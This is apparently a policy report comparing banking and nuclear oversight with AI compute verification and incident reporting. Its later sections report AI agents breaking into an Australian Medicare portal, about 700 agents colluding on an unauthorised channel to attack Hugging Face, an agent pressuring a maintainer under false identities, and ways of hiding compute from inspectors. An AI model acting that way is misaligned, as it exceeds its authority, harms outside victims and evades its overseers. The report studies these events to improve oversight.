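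The PRA also aligned the form with the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has required incident reports since January 2025. A bank active in both London and Frankfurt will still file in both places, but many of the answers should be the same. Some firms also wanted the PRA to copy the EU's detailed thresholds, but it refused. Firms will decide for themselves whether an incident threatens their own soundness, financial stability or, for insurers, their policyholders. Britain has therefore moved closer to other countries on what a report contains than on which incidents require one.

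Ten of the firms that responded asked about near misses, and the PRA answered that firms need not report events that could have caused harm but did not. Under the same rule, a developer would not have to report an AI agent that escaped its test environment but was caught before it damaged anything, yet other developers could learn as much from that case as from a successful attack. An AI version of FIRE would need a broader definition of an incident, even if it kept the same phases and most of the same fields.

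The FSB plans a workshop in 2027 to review how firms and authorities have used the format. It will have little evidence from Britain, because the British rules will be less than a year old.

### Which of these conditions AI agencies meet

Bank supervisors had legal power over firms before they had common rules. They license banks, inspect their records and can restrict their business, so they could make a Basel standard binding at home. Most members of the network of AI testing institutes (NAAIMES) have no such power, so their officials can agree on a test method but cannot impose it at home.

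The Basel Committee already collected confidential figures from more than 100 banks twice a year, and its staff visited 12 of the banks in the 2013 exercise to check how they had arrived at their answers. The AI institutes' joint exercises on open-weight models have not given the institutes comparable information about the most capable closed models.

Countries share an interest in bank supervision because banks lend to one another, and a failure in one country can bring down banks in another, as Herstatt showed. AI harm crosses borders too, as the intrusion into an Australian government website showed. But governments also treat a lead in AI as a military and industrial advantage, much more than they do a lead in banking.

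Coordination in banking, too, depended on market power as well as shared interest. In January 1987 American and British regulators agreed on a capital measure between themselves. Banks from Japan and elsewhere faced the prospect of having to meet it to do business in New York and London, which helped bring other governments to the first Basel agreement in 1988. The EU could apply similar pressure in AI because developers want its customers, but so far it has no partner with a comparably large market.

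Banking has a clear advantage in membership, because the American and Chinese authorities sit on the same committee and worked together on the 2013 study. In AI, both countries vote in SC 42, but China is not a member of NAAIMES.

AI agencies could still copy the 2013 exercise without new legal powers. They could give ten developers the same description of an invented training run, including failed attempts, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and ask each to calculate the total compute. Developers would not have to reveal anything about a real model, so Chinese and American developers could take part equally easily. The exercise would show how much of the variation between published totals comes from differences in method. An important weakness is that a developer could calculate more carefully for the exercise than it does for a regulator, whereas banks in the Basel exercise had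 to submit the estimates they used in their actual accounts.

Incident forms need even less to get started. The FSB designed its form so that firms outside finance could use it too, and the OECD has published common fields for AI incidents. Some AI incidents will reach financial supervisors even in countries with no AI incident law. For example, if an AI agent shuts down a British bank's payments after March 2027 and the failure is serious enough to threaten the bank, the bank will have to report it, with or without such a law.

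## Nuclear material accounts and accident notification

Unlike bank supervisors, who inspect firms in their own country, nuclear inspectors check foreign governments' records, and some of those governments may have something to hide. Their methods therefore matter for compute accounting, where the United States and China have little reason to trust each other's figures. But people who recommend "the nuclear model" for AI often merge three functions that different bodies carry out under different rules.

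| Function | Question it answers | Who does the work | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards accounting | Has anyone taken material that could go into a bomb? | International inspectors | Binding agreements, mostly under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Accident notification | Could radiation reach another country? | The government where the accident happened | The 1986 convention |
| Safety peer review | Do the operators run this plant well? | Engineers from other plants | Mostly voluntary |

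Success at one function is little evidence of success at the others. Before three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011, inspectors had found no sign that Japan was diverting nuclear material.

### The plutonium balance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the accounting system for nuclear material, known as safeguards. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept it. Plant operators measure their material, governments report the figures, and IAEA inspectors check them.

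Reprocessing plants are the hardest to check. They dissolve used reactor fuel in acid to extract plutonium, so inspectors have to measure a liquid moving through tanks and pipes. The IAEA sets out the basic calculation in its safeguards glossary:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and measures 520 kg at the end. According to its records it should have 550 kg, so 30 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA judges such amounts against the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be excluded. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which allows for losses in manufacturing, so 30 kg is nearly four significant quantities.

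An apparent shortfall may also be only measurement error. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% (one standard deviation) when a reprocessing plant closes its balance. On 8,000 kg of plutonium, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities of 8 kg each. If inspectors raised an alarm whenever 8 kg appeared to be missing, they would accuse an honest plant almost every second year.

Inspectors could set the alarm at 132 kg, which a plant with no theft would trigger by chance about one year in twenty. They would still miss a theft of 132 kg half the time. A theft would have to reach about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, for them to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

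Closing the balance every month helps detect a sudden theft. One month's throughput is about 670 kg, so the uncertainty falls to roughly 7 kg, and inspectors would probably notice if 22 kg disappeared at once. It helps much less if a thief takes a little each month. Random errors tend to cancel out over a year, but a badly calibrated instrument is wrong in the same direction every time, and that error can conceal a slow theft.

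The 8-tonne plant is similar to the Rokkasho plant in northern Japan. Greenpeace warned in *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002) that Rokkasho could produce 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and that the IAEA would miss the diversion of tens of kilograms. The plant's commercial start has been delayed many times since. Ehinger and Johnson (2009) accept in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, a report for the US Department of Energy, that measurement alone could not reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity there. The campaigners and the safeguards specialists agree on the limits of the accounts but disagree about whether other checks make up for them.

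### Cameras, seals and surprise visits

At Rokkasho, inspectors rely on about 70 camera systems and more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems. They use twelve cameras to monitor the ponds where used fuel arrives and six more underwater to check that the transport casks leave empty. Inspectors have their own laboratory on site and can make visits at short notice. At other points, the IAEA puts seals on containers and equipment. The seals show whether someone has opened a container, though they do not prevent theft.

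To remove plutonium undetected, an operator would have to falsify the measurements, deceive the cameras and make the plant look normal to an inspector who might arrive the same day. This is much harder than hiding a theft in the measurement error. But nobody can give a single number for the combined chance of detection, although they can for the material balance.

Critics have focused on this weakness. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, urged the IAEA not to neglect basic material accounting in favour of "integrated safeguards", which combine several kinds of check and can reduce routine inspection. Speed is another problem, because the IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn pure plutonium compounds into metal bomb parts in one to three weeks. The Nuclear Proliferation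 Prevention Project, in *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014), argued that the agency could not confidently detect the removal of enough material for many bombs in time. It thought better inspection would not solve this, so it wanted countries to stop building such plants.

Rokkasho also shows that adding checks late is expensive. Most of the monitoring equipment originally had few features to prove that nobody had altered its data, and adding them raised the cost significantly. In one important tank, air bubbles collected under metal sheaths and distorted the pressure readings, so the operator had to cut the sheaths away. Ehinger and Johnson conclude that inspectors, operators and governments should plan together from the design stage.

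All these checks apply to sites that a government has declared. In the early 1990s the IAEA found undeclared nuclear activities in countries whose declared material it was already inspecting. In 1997 it adopted a model for an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but each country has to accept the agreement separately.

### Warning other countries

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union made no public announcement until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, and it entered into force in October. They could move quickly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on the same subject in 1985 and the convention imposed only a narrow duty.

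A government must give notice when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another country. It must immediately tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, when and where. It then adds details such as the likely cause, the amount released, the weather and the protective measures it has taken. The convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty. The government responsible for the accident decides whether the accident meets the conditions for giving notice.

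Accidents with nuclear weapons fall outside this duty. Under the convention, governments may report other nuclear accidents, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states announced in 1986 that they would do so voluntarily. This kept the military powers in the convention but left the reporting of some of the most dangerous accidents to their discretion.

Fukushima was the convention's most serious test. The IAEA was in contact with the Japanese regulator on the day of the earthquake, whereas the Soviet Union had initially kept silent about Chernobyl. But the information from Japan was often late and lacked detail, and the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, flew to Tokyo within a week to ask for more. On 16 March the United States advised its citizens to stay 80 km away from the plant, while Japan's evacuation zone extended 20 km. In April South Korea complained that it had received no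 warning before the operator released contaminated water into the sea.

The convention therefore ensured a warning but did not give other governments enough information to make their own decisions. The IAEA had mostly passed on what Japan told it. In September 2011 the agency's members asked it to provide its own analysis in future emergencies, including how an accident might develop.

A similar rule for AI would apply when an incident had effects across a border. It would have required the US government to warn Australia about the OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government website in June 2026, if it knew about the intrusion. That condition matters more for AI than for nuclear power, because a reactor accident is hard to hide from the national regulator. The rule would also exclude most near misses, as the British reporting rules for banks do.

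### A severity scale and confidential reviews

The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to help the public understand how serious an event is. The scale runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. Countries rate their own events voluntarily and aim to share those at level 2 or above within 24 hours.

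INES also rates events in which nobody was harmed, based on how many layers of protection failed. A 1989 fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain disabled safety systems but released no radiation outside the site, and it is rated 3. A scale for AI could rate an agent that got past two of three barriers in the same way.

An early INES rating can mislead, however. Japan rated the Fukushima accident level 4 on 12 March 2011, level 5 on 18 March and level 7 on 12 April. Level 7 is the highest level, so Fukushima has the same rating as Chernobyl, which released far more radioactive material.

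Reactor operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. It sends teams of experienced staff from other companies to a plant for several weeks to watch the work and interview people. The team then gives the operator a confidential report on its weaknesses. The confidentiality lets managers be frank, and the reviewers know from their own plants which shortcuts people take.

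Outsiders cannot tell whether a plant has acted on advice from the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). The owner of Fukushima Daiichi was a member, but its membership did not prevent the accident. After the accident, WANO made its reviews more frequent and added subjects such as emergency planning. AI developers could organise similar reviews without waiting for governments, although they would have to show competitors how they work. Openness is easier for nuclear operators because those in different countries rarely compete for the same customers.

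### A monitoring network without its treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is not in force. It requires ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications were missing after Russia withdrew its own in 2023. The United States and China have signed the treaty but not ratified it.

The treaty's monitoring network operates anyway. The signatories set up a preparatory commission in Vienna to build it, and about 300 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories are running. Some stations record vibrations in the ground or sound waves in the ocean and air, while others sample the air for radioactive particles. Analysts in Vienna process the data and share the results with member governments. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, although North Korea has never signed the treaty.

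Governments can therefore build and pay for verification before the rule it serves becomes binding. It helped that the treaty specified exactly what engineers had to look for, and that instruments thousands of kilometres away can register an underground explosion whether or not the country responsible cooperates. On-site inspections, which need a government's consent, have to wait until the treaty enters into force.

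Large AI data centres give off some comparable signals. Ansari notes that their heat can show up in infrared images and that analysts can roughly estimate computation from electricity use. But no published study measures how often analysts monitoring power would mistake other work, such as climate simulation, for AI training. A remote network could find large data centres but could not identify what they were computing.

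### Could inspectors balance a compute account?

Inspectors could compare the computation a data centre could have done in a year with the computation its owner declared. A data centre that ran 100,000 chips like those in the earlier compute example all year at 35% of peak speed would perform about 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A 1% error in its account would be 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, enough to hide the training of a model above the EU threshold. A 30% error, equal to the EU's margin for developers' estimates, could hide the training of a model that used more than three times the California threshold.

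Compute also has no equivalent of the closing stock of plutonium that inspectors can measure at the end of the year. Past computation leaves nothing to measure, so inspectors would have to rely on logs, which the operator keeps and could alter. The best independent check would be the number of chips, which limits how much the data centre could have computed.

Chips are also much easier to account for than FLOP. The IAEA distinguishes plants that handle material in bulk, where some discrepancy is normal, from places that hold separate items such as fuel assemblies, where the amount unaccounted for should be zero. Chips are separate items, each with an owner and a location. If a country imported 50,000 and inspectors found 49,000, measurement error would not explain the gap, and someone would have to show where the other 1,000 went.

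Material accounting cannot track some of what matters for AI. A thief who copies a model's weights (its trained parameters) leaves the original in place, so the account would show nothing missing. The files can be terabytes in size, which may make a theft easier to notice in progress but does not help inspectors find the copies. A better training algorithm is even harder to track, because a researcher can take it to a new job. It also reduces the compute needed for a given capability, as if the significant quantity of plutonium shrank every year.

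### What hardware can verify now

Ansari rates 20 proposed ways of monitoring AI hardware, verifying claims about its use or enforcing rules. The ratings are based on Ansari's reading of published work and have not been formally reviewed by experts. They are still useful because advocates often describe all these tools as equally ready.

| What a government wants to know | Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
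|---|---|---|---|
| How much compute a cloud customer uses | Billing and technical records | Now | Misses companies that own their chips |
| What is inside a data centre | Inspection | Now | Needs many staff and gives only a snapshot |
| Where a chip is | Timing its replies to trusted servers | Near term | Well-equipped owners might fake the location |
| Who holds each chip | A registry from factory to disposal | Near term | Depends on a few firms making nearly all the chips |
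| How many operations a chip has done | A tamper-resistant meter on the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Whether a declared training run took place as described | Rerunning samples of it | Needs research | Not yet provably secure |

Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that record its operations, memory use and power consumption. They were easy to include because engineers need them to find faults, but software on the machine can reach them, so an owner who wanted to cheat might change the figures. The counters could help a regulator that deals with cooperative companies, but rival governments would need something closer to a sealed meter. One design puts a separate processor inside a protected casing, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. If someone opens the casing, the processor erases its secret keys.

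Ansari cites estimates that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough are in use. If work had begun in early 2026, the chips would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. By then China may make more of its own advanced chips, and developers may be able to train large models on chips scattered across many sites. Ansari's pessimistic guess is that control over the chip supply will have weakened too far by about 2032.

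Inspectors could instead rerun a sample of the training. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records the data used between them. Inspectors pick a few intervals, repeat the training and compare the results. They could do this on a computer that both sides trust, so that the model never leaves it. This tests whether a declared run took place as described, but it cannot find runs that the developer never declared.

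A developer could also split a training run to stay below a reporting limit, much as a thief might take plutonium in small amounts. Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, showed that the 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP used to train BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, could in principle appear as 58 separate jobs of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. To detect this, cloud providers would have to share customer information with each other or with a regulator.

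Ansari argues that chip security should aim to make tampering detectable, since no device will resist every attack by a state. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protection on one chip, but doing so on thousands without leaving traces that inspectors could find would be far harder. IAEA seals are based on the same reasoning, which makes hardware verification look more achievable than it would if chips had to be tamper-proof.

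### Proposals for an IAEA for AI

Sam Altman of OpenAI and two colleagues proposed an AI body like the IAEA in 2023. Belfield proposes a more detailed plan for an International AI Agency, which would spread the benefits of AI as well as set safeguards. The agency would grow out of the network of government testing institutes, harmonise national rules, monitor compliance and eventually test data centre inspections. A separate agreement would deny advanced chips to countries whose regulation the agency had not certified. Belfield argues for the plan partly on the grounds that the AI chip industry is concentrated. Many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, while the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

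*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a "pause button" that would stop any training run above a set amount of compute. The plan combines a global chip registry with hardware that shuts down at the limit. The paper acknowledges that the technology and the political will are not yet in place. The cap would be a comprehensive limit on AI development, which Washington and Beijing reject, but a registry could exist without such a limit.

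Hatz lists the usual objections to the nuclear analogy: AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a type of weapon, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the work, experts disagree about the dangers, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it can show which policies would fail. Mauricio Baker, whose study of arms control Ansari cites, is more optimistic and thinks preparation could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification was.

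The membership of the nuclear system is a more serious obstacle than any of these. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, accept safeguards under voluntary agreements. The IAEA applies these safeguards at selected facilities, and the states can withdraw material from them. An AI agency on the same pattern would have its strongest powers over countries that do not build the most capable models. Belfield's chip agreement has a related problem, because it builds on American export controls aimed at China.

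Inspections between rivals have a precedent in a US-Soviet treaty under which each country's inspectors visited the other's missile sites from 1988. Ansari also recommends building national rules first, then agreements between two countries, and finally a global system.

Belfield's plan for an agency leaves trial inspections until the final stage, but the IAEA started with them. In 1969, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, the United States let IAEA inspectors into a commercial reprocessing plant at West Valley, New York. According to Ehinger and Johnson, the inspectors followed fuel from two reactors, and mostly watched the operator take measurements and wrote down the readings themselves. They borrowed many of their procedures from the plant's customers, who already sent people to check how much plutonium they were owed.

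Cloud customers have a similar interest in checking how much compute they have paid for. An AI version of West Valley could cover one data centre and one training run, with foreign inspectors counting the chips and comparing billing records with the declared total. It would need the host government's permission and a willing company, but no treaty or new hardware.

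## Shared definitions and national duties for reporting AI incidents

Foreign inspectors could count every chip in OpenAI's data centres without learning that one of the company's agents had got into an Australian government portal. Other governments find out about such an incident only if the developer, the victim or a journalist tells them. The OECD has defined AI incidents and published a common form for describing them. The EU, California and China have made some reports compulsory, and New York will do so in January 2027.

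### The OECD's definitions

The OECD published its definitions in 2024. An *AI incident* is an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or other harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
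- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An *AI hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. If a hospital's software recommends ten times the right dose and the patient falls ill, that is an incident, but if a nurse spots the mistake and withholds the drug, it is a hazard. A flaw that would let a stranger change the doses is also a hazard, even if nobody has used it. The OECD therefore puts near misses in the same category as warnings, although investigators can usually learn more from a near miss because something went wrong.

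In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. The mandatory fields cover basic facts, such as what happened and how severe the harm was. The optional fields add detail about the system, the industry that used it and how far it could act without a person's approval.

The framework is voluntary, sets no deadline for reports and designates no authority to receive them. A government can copy the fields into its own form and add others. The short mandatory section suits countries with few specialists but works less well for incidents involving AI agents. Two governments that exchanged only the mandatory fields might not learn how much autonomy an agent had, which a third country would want to know before checking its own systems.

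### What news reports can and cannot count

The OECD also runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which finds cases in news reports and classifies them automatically. Each entry has a machine-written summary, an explanation of the classification, and a notice that the entry does not represent the OECD's official views.

The monitor's automation produces some odd entries. The OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026) explains that the outage caused no harm under the definitions, yet the monitor still lists it. The OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026) is dated 11 May, but its summary places the fault on 11 June. These mistakes are harmless individually, but they can distort monthly counts.

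The AI Incident Database, a separate project that relies on human editors, lists the Medicare breach as incident 1707. In incident 1228, somebody put data about applicants to an Australian housing programme into ChatGPT in March 2025, and the state government disclosed the leak that October. Each counts as one incident, although a person caused the housing leak and an AI agent broke into a server in the Medicare breach.

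A rising count of reported incidents could mean that AI systems fail more often, that more people use them or that more journalists write about them. Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many systems were running. News reports also omit incidents that companies and their victims don't disclose. By early October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents had misbehaved, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Only a few of those organisations' names are public.

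In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company estimates that there have probably been more than 80 incidents of unauthorised behaviour during training or testing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 between July and October. He sells security services and does not show how he reached his total, but his estimate and OpenAI's figure both suggest that news reports cover only a minority of cases.

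### The Hiroshima questionnaire

In 2023 the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, under its Hiroshima AI Process. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a questionnaire in which companies explain how they follow the code, and it publishes their answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

In one part of the questionnaire, companies state whether they have a process for handling incidents and whether they share information with other developers. Readers can compare competitors' answers, but the answers do not list the incidents themselves. Companies describe their own procedures, and neither the G7 nor the OECD checks whether staff follow them. The questionnaire is still useful to a government that wants to know in advance how a foreign developer would handle a failure.

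### Five compulsory schemes

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | May data go abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | National authority where the incident happened | Officials must protect trade secrets and security information | Yes, to regulators in countries that have a confidentiality arrangement with the EU |
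| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same harms | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | The same | The same |
| California | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public-records requests | Officials may pass reports to the federal government; no provision for foreign ones |
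| New York, from January 2027 | Close to California's | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | New state AI office | Broadly as in California | No provision for foreign governments |
| China, general cybersecurity rule | Cyber incidents above a set severity, with or without AI | 1 to 4 hours, depending on the victim | Sector regulator, police or cyberspace authority | Officials must protect trade secrets and personal data | Data stored in China needs official approval before it goes to foreign courts or police |

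The EU's reporting rule for high-risk systems is not yet of practical use because it depends on the high-risk provisions, which will not start before December 2027. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, had expected reporting to begin in August 2026, before the EU postponed those provisions.

The AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents since August 2025. It doesn't set deadlines in days, so the code of practice does. A developer that signs the code, as OpenAI has, commits to reporting within two days if a model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It also commits to sending updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a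 final report within 60 days after that.

California requires reports on a much narrower set of events. Its law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer that loses control of an agent has to report it only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The only category that doesn't require harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

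The New York legislature first passed a broader definition, which covered a frontier model acting without a user's request if the episode gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The state dropped that definition and the clause on distilled models when it adopted California's wording. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover the recent incidents with OpenAI's agents.

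China places the duty to report on whoever runs the affected network, while the European and American laws place it on the AI company. A Chinese hospital whose records an agent had copied would have to report within hours, but the rule would not by itself require the agent's developer to report anything. The rule therefore produces a fast warning only if the victim notices the attack.

### Control incidents

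In the US, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on 16 October 2026 that defines an incident by what the AI did, whether or not anyone came to harm. NIST worked through its AI testing centre, CAISI, now called CAISSI.

According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a *control incident* occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on their task, or the measures that keep people in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. A *control near miss* is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

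Suppose a company asks an agent to compare prices and the agent places an order. A significant order would be a control incident, even if the goods turned out to be useful. If a payment limit stopped the order, it would be a near miss. If a fraudster had hidden an instruction to buy in a web page, the purchase would count as instructed, and the company would treat it as an ordinary cyberattack.

The guidance contains ten practices, from preparation to reporting. Developers should expect agents to find mistakes in the restrictions around them. When an agent breaks out, developers should shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents and preserve the evidence, including the model's weights, its reasoning and the actions the system refused. Before restarting, they should check that the new controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it.

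They should also notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those whose systems it used only to reach another target, and share a timeline with them. Once they have met their legal duties, the guidance recommends reporting control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA. Where appropriate, they should tell the public as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

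All of this is voluntary. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from a workshop in May, distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notification to a designated authority, from information sharing, an ongoing exchange among companies, researchers and governments. Developers' submissions to CAISSI under the October guidance are closer to information sharing, because the agency cannot demand a report or penalise a late one.

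The word "uninstructed" is hard to apply early in an investigation. Whether a hidden instruction misled an agent is usually among the last things investigators find out, and a company may need weeks to rule it out. If the company waits until then to classify the incident, the victim has to wait too. The banks' form, FIRE, avoids this delay by having separate fields for the event and its cause, and an AI form could do the same.

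### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model it did not intend to release. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from documents the government tabled in parliament.

The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system, and found a way to run commands on the server through the public page without a password. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), it read program files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened any patient's records.

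OpenAI discovered the breach when it reviewed old test runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August, 55 days after the event. The company took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. At 2.42 a.m. Australian time on 10 September, it emailed a public tip-off inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff read the email the next afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the cyber-intelligence agency, that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September.

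The next table applies each scheme to these facts. The third column gives the reporting deadline OpenAI would have faced if the scheme had covered the case and the company had discovered the breach on 12 August.

| Scheme | Would the case count? | Latest date for a report | Who would hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definitions | As a hazard, and arguably as an incident | None | Nobody, until the press reported it |
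| EU, high-risk systems | No; a research model is not a high-risk system, and the rules had not started | 27 August | A national authority, if it had happened in the EU |
| EU, general-purpose models | Probably not; there was no serious harm | 17 August, using the five-day limit | AI Office |
| California | No; nobody was hurt | 27 August | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | No; the law had not started, and nobody was hurt | 15 August | State AI office |
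| China | Only if the portal had been in China and the damage serious enough | Hours after the portal's operator found out | Chinese authorities |
| US guidance of October 2026 | Yes | None | Services Australia, and the American agencies if OpenAI chose |

Under the OECD definitions, the classification depends on whether unauthorised entry to a government server already counts as harm to property. Australian ministers called the impact minor, which suggests the event was a hazard. It is also unclear whether the EU's general-purpose rules apply, because the model was for internal use only and the Act mostly regulates models that companies place on the market.

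Under most of these schemes, whether a company must report an incident depends on what happened to be on the server. If the portal had held patients' records and the incident had happened in Europe, the agent might have infringed people's fundamental rights, and the EU's reporting duty could then have applied, even though the agent's behavior and the failure of OpenAI's controls would have been the same. If companies report only the incidents that happen to cause such harm, a regulator who wants to know whether developers can contain their agents gets a distorted sample.

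Every deadline in the table would have fallen at least two weeks before OpenAI's email. But none of the laws would have required the report to be sent to Australia. The EU could have passed it on under a confidentiality arrangement, and California could have given it to the US federal government, which would then have had to decide whether to warn Australia. Only the American guidance calls for the developer to contact the foreign victim directly, and it is voluntary.

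Reporting deadlines would also not have affected the first 55 days, since they start when a company becomes aware of an incident. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected this activity and alerted staff for an urgent review, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). A legal duty to monitor agents during training would probably have helped Australia more than a shorter deadline.

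The first report also appears to have been wrong about credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. OpenAI's email said it had found no evidence that the model accessed them, and the briefing for the responsible Australian minister repeated this on 18 September. Ten days later, according to IT-Online, OpenAI listed credentials among the items the model had retrieved. Early reports often contain errors, and a victim who relies on the first version may not change its passwords. This is a good argument for compulsory follow-up reports like those in the EU's code of practice.

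OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thinks it is better to give partial information early. After changing its procedures, OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another case within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*.

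### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

METR investigated the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face and reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The American definition would cover this as a control incident, since the definition refers to one or more agents. California's definition probably would not, because nobody died or was injured, unless the agents' deception of OpenAI showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Democratic congressman Greg Casar responded by calling for mandatory disclosure of security incidents and regular independent testing, according to The National (2026).

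OpenAI introduced its own voluntary reporting framework on 16 September. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety teams put it on one of three tracks. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. It has no fixed timetable for large investigations, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack would have gone on this last track. Many cases that affect outsiders would also go on it, although outsiders have the most urgent need to know.

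An attack like this is also hard to count. It could be one incident, because it had one victim, or 700, because that many agents took part. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July, agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs, and investigators identified 19 separate actions. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press its maintainer, who refused. A country could record ten events or nineteen from these tests, depending on whether it counts runs or actions. A common form should have separate fields for runs, agents, actions and victims, so that each country can apply its own counting method to the same data.

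### Harm with several authors

All the agents at Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, so responsibility for reporting was clear. Responsibility is much less clear when systems from different companies react to one another. Fernández Ashman and colleagues point to Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms responded to each other and prices rose without anyone arranging it. Each station's software may have worked as its maker intended. In the 2010 "Flash Crash", automated trading systems reacted to one another so quickly that shares lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes.

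The European Commission's draft guidelines on reporting for high-risk systems assume that one system causes an incident through one occurrence. A company whose software only contributed to an incident could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a state-linked group had split a cyberattack into innocent-looking tasks. Fernández Ashman and colleagues think this attack would not clearly be reportable under the draft either, because no single task did the damage.

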